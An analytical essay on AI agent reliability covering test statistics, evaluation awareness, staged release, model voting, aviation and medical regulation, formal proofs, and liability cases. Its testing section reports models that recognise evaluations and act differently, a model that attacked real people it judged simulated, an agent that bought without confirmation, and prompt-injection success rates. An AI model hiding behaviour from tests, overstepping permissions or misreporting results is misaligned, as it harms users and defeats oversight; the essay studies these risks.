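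An agent's behaviour can change even when its model is frozen. New data alone crashed CrowdStrike's Falcon software, and an agent constantly reads new data, such as web pages and emails, any of which may affect what it does next. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use than they did in testing.

Adams's figures on repair depended on people using a program much as they had before. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a general agent has no fixed operational profile, because it may encounter tools, websites and requests that its designers didn't list. They add that "failure" is hard to define when an agent reaches the right result by breaking a rule. A company can reduce both problems by giving an agent a narrow job with written rules. The airline tasks were like this, and agents generally behaved more consistently on them than on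 GAIA's open-ended questions.

### Ordinary software also fails silently

Defenders of agents can reply that ordinary software has also failed erratically and silently. Most of the faults in Gray's logs disappeared on a second try. The Pentium gave wrong answers without any sign of an error, and Horizon's false shortfalls looked like real ones for years. AECL's engineers could not at first reproduce the Therac-25 overdose. If people could live with such software, occasional erratic or silent failures alone do not make an agent unacceptable.

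The reply is right that ordinary software never had all four properties all the time. But once someone had found the cause of those failures, engineers could describe exactly when they would occur and remove the cause, even if that meant replacing the chip. No one can yet do the same for a model's tendency to hallucinate. The Pentium's error was also very rare. Intel estimated that it affected one in 9 billion random divisions, while GPT-6 Sol gave inconsistent answers to 20 of the 226 questions about satellite images.

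Tandem's computers handled erratic faults by retrying the operation, and this can work for agents too. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in two independent tries 99 per cent of the time. But Tandem's system retried only because it had detected the first failure. If an agent reports a failed refund as complete, nobody will try again, and if it reports a completed refund as failed, a second try may pay the customer twice.

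## Testing and certifying agents, 2024 to 2026

A shop that wants to let an agent issue refunds can run the agent many times and count its mistakes, since reading the model won't reveal which requests the agent will get wrong. Testers have long used this method to judge programs too complicated to check in full.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the shop wants to be confident that the agent mishandles fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests. By the 3/n bound, testers need 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 runs without a failure. An agent that failed once in 10,000 requests on average would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many:

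0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05

A test with one failure needs about 47,000 runs to support the same claim, and a test with two failures needs about 63,000.

This calculation holds whether or not the agent is deterministic, as long as the test requests are a fair sample of real ones and the trials are independent. An agent that always fails on the same 1 request in 10,000 and handles the rest perfectly makes as many mistakes on average as an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any request. Both have the same chance of passing the test.

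Testers lose that independence if they reuse requests. Suppose they collect 300 requests and run each one 100 times, which also makes 30,000 runs. If the agent always fails on 1 per cent of the requests that customers make, there is a 5 per cent chance that the 300 include none of those requests, and repeating the 300 does not reduce that chance. The test can therefore rule out a rate of such failures above 1 in 100, but not a lower one. Such repeatable failures were common among the best models in the satellite-image test.

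Agents are easier to test on this scale than aircraft software, because testers can run many copies at once. If a run takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies can finish 30,000 runs in five hours, though someone still has to judge the results. If the checker overlooks half of the failures, a test that finds none supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000. Even a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about one mistake a day for a business handling 10,000 requests a day, and is far from the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

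### Unfamiliar requests and deliberate attacks

A general agent has no fixed operational profile for testers to copy. If 1 per cent of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, and the agent gets a tenth of those wrong, its failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit that the test seemed to establish.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents' failures by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, explains that language models do not reliably separate their owner's instructions from other text, and reading other people's text is part of an agent's normal work. The survey cites a study that tried such attacks on 30 agents in 1,054 test cases. Against an agent built on GPT-4, the attacks succeeded in roughly one in four cases. GPT-4 is now several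 generations old, so that rate is weak evidence about current models.

Even a very low attack success rate offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If one wording in 10,000 fools the agent, one who tries 10,000 different wordings has about a 63 per cent chance of success.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests also mislead if the agent recognises them and behaves differently. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers had written that behaviour deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code, but a language model can learn to spot tests without anyone intending it.

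*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 2 December 2026, describes tests of AI models before their release. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure does not measure how often the test results were misleading, because a model can consider whether it is being evaluated and still behave as it would elsewhere.

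Anthropic's own audits come closer to addressing that question, because they examined the model's internal activity as well as the text it wrote. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts contained evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

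*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which one model cheated less when told it was being tested. The task tempted models to take a shortcut, and in half of the comparison it began with a sentence stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, the comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes the same pattern in research by the testing organisation Apollo Research, where covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being in a test.

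Testers can't rely on a model to mention that it has identified a test. In UK AISI tests cited in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

Models also make the opposite mistake of taking real people for simulated ones. During a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing around it is real. A model that makes this mistake could harm real customers.

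### What happens to a repair when the model changes

If the supplier replaces the model every month, the shop needs a new test of 30,000 runs every month.

An update can also undo an earlier repair. Suppose engineers trained a model to stop refunding orders that had never been delivered to the shop's own customers. Unless the next round of training includes examples of the old mistake, the model can drift back towards it. Repairs made through instructions can also fail, because a new instruction can conflict with an old one, and wording that engineers adjusted for one model may have less effect on its successor.

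Newer versions sometimes get worse at particular tasks, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on the satellite-image questions and the GPT-6.2 models did at reporting obstacles. Neither comparison follows a specific repair through an update, so they show that losing repairs is a realistic danger but not how often it happens.

Regression tests still work well when a repair has disappeared completely. If the old mistake returns in half of all runs, five runs have a 97 per cent chance of exposing it. But if it returns in 1 run out of 50, even 59 runs will miss it 30 per cent of the time. A team with a list of 200 past mistakes would need 11,800 runs after every update to test for each one 59 times.

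Passing these tests shows that the agent still handles the listed requests in the listed wordings. If the supplier also trained the model on those requests, passing shows even less, since the model may have learned the answers without learning the general rule.

### Releasing an agent in stages

A company that can't establish a failure rate in advance can still limit how many people a bad version reaches by using a staged release. It gives the new version to a small share of customers, watches the results, and then either expands the release or returns to the old version (a rollback). CrowdStrike's faulty file did so much damage because the company sent it to everyone at once.

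A staged release protects mainly against large, frequent failures. Suppose the shop gives a new agent 1 per cent of its 10,000 daily requests. If the agent mishandles 1 request in 20, there is a 99 per cent chance of at least one mistake among the first day's 100 requests. But the agent would need 300 days to handle 30,000 requests, and the supplier would probably have changed the model again by then.

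Testing agents on real requests has the advantage that testers don't have to invent them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. It recommends relying more on staged release, live monitoring, incident-handling procedures, and permission to operate that companies must renew.

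All of this depends on noticing failures. Companies commonly use one AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and the text in which it plans them. UK AISI warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Rollbacks also restore only the software, so they can't recall an email or recover money that a customer has already spent.

### Asking a person to approve

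Another precaution is to have a person approve each action before the agent takes it. The best case for this comes from IBM's formal code inspections, in which reviewers worked from written checklists. Fagan reported that these inspections in some cases found up to 80 per cent of errors before testing began (cited in Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, 2026). A reviewer who caught 80 per cent of an agent's failures would reduce them from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000.

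By contrast, a shop assistant who approves 200 refunds a day will see a bad one only about once a week if 1 in 1,000 is wrong. Syed and colleagues warn that such arrangements risk approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, and automation bias, in which they trust the machine over their own judgement. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler likewise pressed a key to continue past an error message.

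Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which code reviewers with AI help found more minor problems but no more serious ones. They also cite evidence that developers rely too much on AI output and that AI-written code changes need more rounds of review than human-written ones. Code reviewers can at least see the whole change, but someone approving a refund may see only the agent's summary, which can leave out the reason the refund is wrong.

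The request for approval must also come from ordinary code that the agent can't bypass. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, once made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Approval is more useful if the shop reserves it for a few large or irreversible actions, so that the assistant has time to check the order records.

### Asking several models

The shop could instead ask several models and follow the majority, but the models may make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson had shown that programs written separately by students often fail on the same inputs, and language models have more in common than those students did, since many learn from similar text by similar methods.

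*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Their errors were correlated, especially when the models came from the same developer or were more accurate. More accurate models may therefore be less likely to catch one another's mistakes.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images and estimated that together they were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. If each model were right 90 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 17 independent models would be wrong about once in 90,000 questions, while a majority vote of three would be wrong about once in 36. On 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of the study's questions, the majority was wrong although the best single model was right.

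The pattern was similar in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote did not always produce it. Comparing a vote with the best model is a severe test because the vote includes the weakest models, but it is the comparison that matters to a buyer who could use the best model alone.

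Other research is more favourable to voting. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) found that voting made answers more accurate and trustworthy on arithmetic problems and on questions about clinical data given to the models. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a method in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. This raised the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points.

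These results are compatible. A model that slips in a long calculation is likely to slip in a different place next time, so the wrong answers vary and the right one gets the most votes. A model that has learned something false about Colombian law will repeat it, and other models may have learned the same thing, so voting cannot correct the error. Bugaud improved on ordinary voting by giving less weight to models from the same family, though the largest gain on any of three tests was about 2.5 percentage points.

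### What aviation and medical regulators propose

Aviation authorities have not tried to fit language models into their existing rules for critical software. Those rules require developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but no particular lines of code implement what a model has learned. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency noted that the performance of learned systems depends heavily on the data used in training and operation.

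EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The rules apply to systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work cooperatively with them (Level 2). They cover supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (looking for patterns in unlabelled data). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that generative models, which include the language models behind most agents, are left for a later extension. Until EASA adds them, manufacturers have no agreed way to show that a generative model is safe in a critical function.

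Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that in September EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper that extends to future Level 3 systems that may operate with no person present. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or facts. An unofficial summary, mefby's *EASA AI concept paper*, also lists large language models. A concept paper is guidance and does not permit anyone to fly with such a system.

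The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants the restrictions to stay strict. Quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions, and it objects to accepting less control over a system just because it is called AI.

In the United States, the FAA published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. It separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, and it proposes starting with applications where a failure would do little harm. The roadmap sets no binding requirements, and the FAA still requires deterministic execution for flight-critical software. Engineers can make a language model deterministic, as the experiments with batch sizes showed, but the link between requirements and code would still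 be missing.

The FDA has gone further in dealing with software that changes. In December 2024 it issued final guidance on the "predetermined change control plan", which a manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can submit along with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The method for making and testing each change, including the results it must achieve.
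3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

The maker of a program that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release each retrained version that passes the agreed tests without asking again. A change outside the plan may need a new application. In effect, the FDA approves a test procedure along with the first version. This works if the maker can say in advance what the program is for and what counts as a correct answer.

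The FDA judges each device by its intended use and has no general ban on generative models. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorised any such device.

### Can reliability engineering cope with open-ended work?

Rabanser and colleagues think agents need the discipline that aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing already have. They drew four requirements from those industries: a system should behave consistently, cope with disturbances, signal when it is likely to fail and keep the harm from its failures within limits. They leave the harm requirement out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the rest of the time would look good on average. They think a modest system can be highly reliable within the range of work it is built for.

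The objection is that a general agent has no such range. Syed and colleagues argue that it has to be safe in situations outside its training, and that errors can build up over many steps between human checks. Testers can't sample requests nobody has thought of, and the FDA's approach would fail for a device whose maker could not say what it was for.

The objection is right about an agent that takes on any task, because a failure rate can only be stated for a particular set of tasks. It is much weaker for the refund agent, because the requests resemble last month's and the shop has written down the rules. The shop can sample real requests, count failures and test again after an update. A company that wants evidence of reliability may therefore have to give up some of the generality that makes agents attractive.

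Brooker, in *It’s time to be right*, a 2026 talk by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that defect rates will limit the use of agents more than their capabilities will. Brooker sorts agents by how often users meet defects and how serious those defects are, and asks who would use each kind:

| | Minor defects | Serious defects |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | People for whom rough work is good enough | Almost nobody |
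| Rare | Everybody | Experts who can review and repair the work |

The top left includes summarising an email about a children's football league. It also includes Brooker's experience with an agent that needed five attempts to draw a well-known statistical curve and kept insisting that Brooker was wrong about its shape. An agent with rare but serious defects is suitable only for experts, because finding such a defect can take more understanding than producing the work did. Brooker wants benchmarks to record how serious each failure is. An agent that succeeds once in ten attempts is of little use if the other nine contain serious errors that are hard to notice.

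Brooker presents this as a hypothesis, without measurements, and works for a company that sells tools for making agents more dependable. Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, and they cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. The argument also implies that buyers can make defects less serious themselves while they wait for better models. If the shop's payment system refuses any refund above £20 without a person's approval, the agent's mistakes will cost less, even if it makes as many as before.

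## What proof can and cannot cover in a system with agents

A payment system that blocks large refunds without a person's approval is ordinary code. Engineers can test it, repair it and even prove it correct, regardless of what they can prove about the agent that uses it. In 1991 such proofs were rare because they took much skilled labour. Language models have since made them much less laborious.

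### CompCert and seL4

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a 2005 compiler for the programming language C, among the first major successes in proving large programs correct. Its proof shows that the translated program behaves as the original C program should. McCarthy had warned that a faulty compiler, among other things, could still cause errors after a program was proved correct. Around 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested several C compilers on randomly generated programs and found wrong translations in all of them, but CompCert's errors came from parts that its proof did not cover.

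seL4 is an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof, from 2009, shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. The original proof took the compiler and the hardware on trust. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of the program. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the developers of a language for verified programs.

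At seL4's rate, one person verifies about 435 lines of code a year. Verifying a program of 10 million lines, smaller than the telephone exchanges Hoare described, would take about 23,000 person-years.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in program proofs, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a defence against AI systems that can now easily find and exploit bugs.

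The specifications came from existing tests. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Such a test covers only the inputs it tries. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into statements about every input under 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statements are that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The work took a few weeks.

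*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof and that a proof checker called Rocq confirmed them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Dijkstra had called 66 lines of proof per line of program a caricature. One line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs probably exceed that ratio.

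Some libraries sometimes crashed, so Claude had to repair them before it could prove that the repaired versions never crash. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed. One was in libexpat, which reads XML files. Certain inputs made it write past the end of the memory set aside for them. The proof for a repaired library covers only the repaired version, so it doesn't help people who still run the old one.

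The proofs also assume a simplified computer. Each program runs as a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions, so the proofs do not cover race conditions like the one in the cash machines. The programs are for RISC-V processors, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026).

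Leip works for Zellic, a security company that began a similar project for x86 in September 2026. A routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the simple RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version that Zellic had to handle. Zellic's first published proof assumes a particular processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash while starting up.

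A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Horizon, for example, could report a false shortfall without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for behaviour that breaks the unwritten rules of how a program should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To prove that a program's answers are right, engineers need a specification of the right answers, which sometimes exists. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard.

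### The objections of 1979 again

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected that nobody would read long program proofs, but nobody needs to if a machine checks them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they hallucinate. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. An agent therefore can't easily pass off a failed proof as valid the way it can report a failed refund as complete.

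Critics of formal verification also objected that programs change too often for proofs to keep up. That objection is weaker if a model can redo a proof in weeks or less. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) adds that AI has increased not only the supply of proofs but also the demand for them, because agents now write programs that nobody fully understands.

Their objection about specifications still holds. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that no proof checker can determine whether the mathematical description of the program matches the actual program, or whether the specification matches what people want.

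Researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database that runs on several computers at once, keeps its copies in agreement. Etcd uses a published method called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the description from the Raft paper's appendix. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same project, descriptions by leading models scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax and about 46 per cent for matching the real code.

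The other example began with a deliberately false claim, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. A model that translates mathematics into formal statements added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable and a checker would accept the proof. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose formal statements were acceptable to the computer 89.5 per cent of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5 per cent of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that it needs experts, but these figures come from other researchers.

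Anthropic and Theorem avoided the Etcd problem by proving statements about the compiled programs themselves. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy the functions of CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code, into a language for proofs. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. The work has covered 16 per cent of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. But Python has no precise written definition, so when CPython does something odd that its manual doesn't mention, a person has to decide whether it is a bug.

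Some tools now divide the work this way. With GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype made with Microsoft Research, people review a statement of what the software should do, an agent writes the code, and a proof checker checks the code against that statement. Tests cover whatever the team cannot prove.

### What a proof can cover in a refund agent

Suppose a shop lets an agent request refunds but not send money. Only a short piece of ordinary code can do that. The shop wants no refund to exceed what the customer paid, and none to go out without a recorded approval. For a refund of x on order n, the code is, in outline:

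```
if x is not more than 0, refuse
if refunded(n) + x is more than paid(n), refuse
if there is no unused approval for x on order n, refuse
mark that approval as used
add x to refunded(n)
send x to the customer who paid for order n
```

The invariant is that the total refunded on each order never exceeds what the customer paid, and that every refund has its own approval. It holds at the start, when the shop has refunded nothing. If it holds before a request, it also holds afterwards. When the code refuses the request, nothing changes. When the code pays, the second line has ensured that the new total is within the limit, and the third that an approval exists. So the invariant holds after every request.

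If a customer paid £50 and has already been refunded £30, the code blocks a further refund of £25 but allows one of £20 with an approval. It also blocks any refund on an order number the agent has made up, because nobody paid for that order.

The proof covers every request the agent could make, including one that an attacker has planted in an email. It does not depend on the language model, so if the supplier replaces the model, the shop must test the agent again, but the proof about the payment code still holds. That code also has all four properties of the Zune loop, so an engineer can trace any mistake found in it and fix it permanently.

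Even this specification is easy to get wrong. The rule "no refund exceeds the amount paid" allows two refunds of £50 on a £50 order, because neither is too large by itself. A proof that the code follows that rule would be valid but of little use to the shop. The code above avoids the problem by adding up earlier refunds. It must also finish one request before starting the next, or two simultaneous requests could both pass the check. The proof also assumes that the sales records are correct, that the agent has no other way to send money, and that it cannot write approvals itself.

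Companies already prove rules of this kind. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof for a blockchain, which is a shared record of payments. The proof shows that the sender of any accepted transaction will be able to pay its fee. It took four person-weeks in July 2025, when agents were much less helpful than they are now.

No proof can show that the customer deserved the refund, and an agent that turned down every customer would still satisfy the invariant. Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The shop could require complaints within 30 days of delivery, and the code could check the date, but the shop's records don't show whether the lamp broke in the van or in the customer's kitchen. The shop could ask for a photograph, but a person or another model would have to judge it. Managers also make exceptions, for a loyal customer or a late birthday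 present, and nobody has written down all the exceptions they would make.

The recorded approval proves that someone approved the refund, but that person may have stopped reading the requests weeks earlier.

### Simple checks around complicated parts

Long before language models, engineers put simple safeguards around parts they could not fully trust. The Therac-20's protective circuits could keep the beam off regardless of what its software did. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to build this kind of safeguard in software. The Boeing 777 had a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's, and the aircraft had to stay within the range of conditions that the simpler one could handle. The engineers needed strong evidence that the simpler controller worked, but could accept weaker evidence for the sophisticated one.

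A check of this kind can prevent only harm that it can detect. John Rushby, a specialist in safety-critical software, argued in the 1980s that a small trusted core can guarantee that certain things never happen, but not that the rest of the system does its job. A check can detect an excessive refund from the amount. If an agent writes emails, a check can limit who receives them, but it cannot ensure that what they say is true.

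Refusing an agent's action must also be safe. A customer can wait a day for a refund, but the Boeing 777 needed a second controller to take over if the first was turned off.

Many small actions can add up to a large loss even if the check allows each one. If the shop pays refunds under £20 without approval, an agent that goes wrong could send thousands of them. A daily limit of £500 on these refunds would cap the loss, however many the agent tried to send.

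The method therefore suits an agent with a few narrow tools. An agent with access to a web browser and the shop's whole computer system can act in so many ways that no short piece of code could check them all.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending proof from the code around an AI system to its effects on the world. Their co-authors included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system would have three components:

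- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what people are unsure about.
- A safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The refund code is a very small example. Its world model is a table of orders, payments and approvals, and its specification is the invariant.

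Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in AI systems whose failures would be as serious as those of aircraft or nuclear power plants. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also credit better theory with making bridges safer. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas fewer than 0.4 per cent now fail in a decade. De Millo and colleagues had used bridges to argue nearly the opposite, that engineers manage without perfection.

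Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Fetzer objected that a proof covers only a model, and his objection is stronger here than it was for computers, because there is much less evidence for any model of how people will respond to an AI system. Supporters reply that engineers can prove parts correct separately, using what one proof guarantees as an assumption in the next. Chip designers do prove parts of their designs correct, but they still test the whole design with random inputs.

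Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is hard to define formally and suggest using several specifications at once. Where the world model is uncertain, they want it to make cautious assumptions, which can leave more decisions to people. Suppose the shop requires that no more than 1 in 100 refunds for broken goods go to people whose claims are false, and it knows only that between 1 and 20 per cent of such claims are false. A cautious model would assume 20 per cent, so the verifier could not approve a policy of paying every claim, and the agent would have to pass many claims to a person. A model that assumed 1 per cent would let the agent pay every claim, but the true rate of mistakes could be 20 times the limit.

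The proposal is therefore most convincing where the surroundings are well understood and people can agree on what counts as harm, as with a bridge or a chemical plant. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on the proposal.

The proofs of 2026 have made the verifier's work much easier, but their world models describe only computers. Although manufacturers publish manuals that define what each processor instruction should do, Zellic still needed a list of assumptions to prove something about one small program. The shop would have to model its customers and couriers without any such manual.

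## Who pays when an agent errs, 2024 to 2026

Tests and proofs will not catch every mistake agents make, so someone has to pay for the rest. So far that has usually been the business or person using the AI system, and rarely the company that built it.

### A false promise and invented cases

In November 2022, after the death of Jake Moffatt's grandmother, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but linked to a page on the site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare, flew, and then applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

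A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Air Canada denied that it was liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, since customers have no reason to trust one part of a website less than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

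Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website, so the tribunal did not need to know who had supplied it or why it gave the wrong answer. Any claim against the supplier was a matter for the airline. The decision does not bind other courts.

Courts have fined lawyers who file invented citations for a similar reason, since a lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for having checked it and cannot hand that duty to a tool. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and stood by them after the other side could not find them. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were false. It refused to award costs to the opposing lawyers, who had not noticed the false quotations.

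In both kinds of case, the people harmed had dealt with the user of the AI system, who could have checked its output. The developer had made them no promise, and had usually warned users that the system could make mistakes. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of its warnings to users and partly because the journalist had soon realised that the story was untrue.

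A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes, but if an agent sends a payment by itself, its user may not be able to check anything until the money has gone.

### Banks and their customers' agents

TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues* quotes Mike Lozanoff, a JPMorgan Chase executive, asking, "Could the agent hallucinate and buy something we didn't tell it to buy?" Lozanoff said it was unclear who would have to correct such a purchase. In autumn 2026, several large American banks said they would not be responsible for doing so.

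Wells Fargo's new online access terms took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says it may treat a request made through a customer's AI tool as if the customer had made it. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the agreement as deeming such transactions authorised "without further verification". The customer also bears the risk that someone has manipulated the agent, for example by prompt injection. Customers who withdraw an agent's access must tell the bank and keep evidence that they did so.

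Other banks are trying to keep outside agents out. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank would block them from customers' accounts. Citi does not let them log in or make transactions. Bank of America is limiting their access until it has worked out who is liable for payments that an AI system authorises, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

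In November, Citi added a caution about outside agents to its user agreement (PYMNTS, *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reported that all three banks had told customers they might have to pay for an agent's mistakes. A customer who gives an agent a password anyway may therefore both break the bank's rules and bear the loss.

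Federal law could still override these terms. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly, and a contract cannot waive that protection. But the limit may not apply to agents, according to CBA, a trade body for American retail banks. If a customer gives a card or password to another person, who then makes a payment the customer did not intend, the customer may be liable for it. Suppose an agent sends $2,000 of rent to the wrong account. The bank loses $1,950 if the transfer counts as unauthorised, but the customer loses all $2,000 if the exception for shared cards and passwords applies. That exception was written for people, and nobody has settled whether it extends to software or to the company that runs it. Business accounts do not have the $50 protection.

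Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, although officials thought the law might need clarifying. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in December regulators were examining whether the banks' liability policies were unfair to customers.

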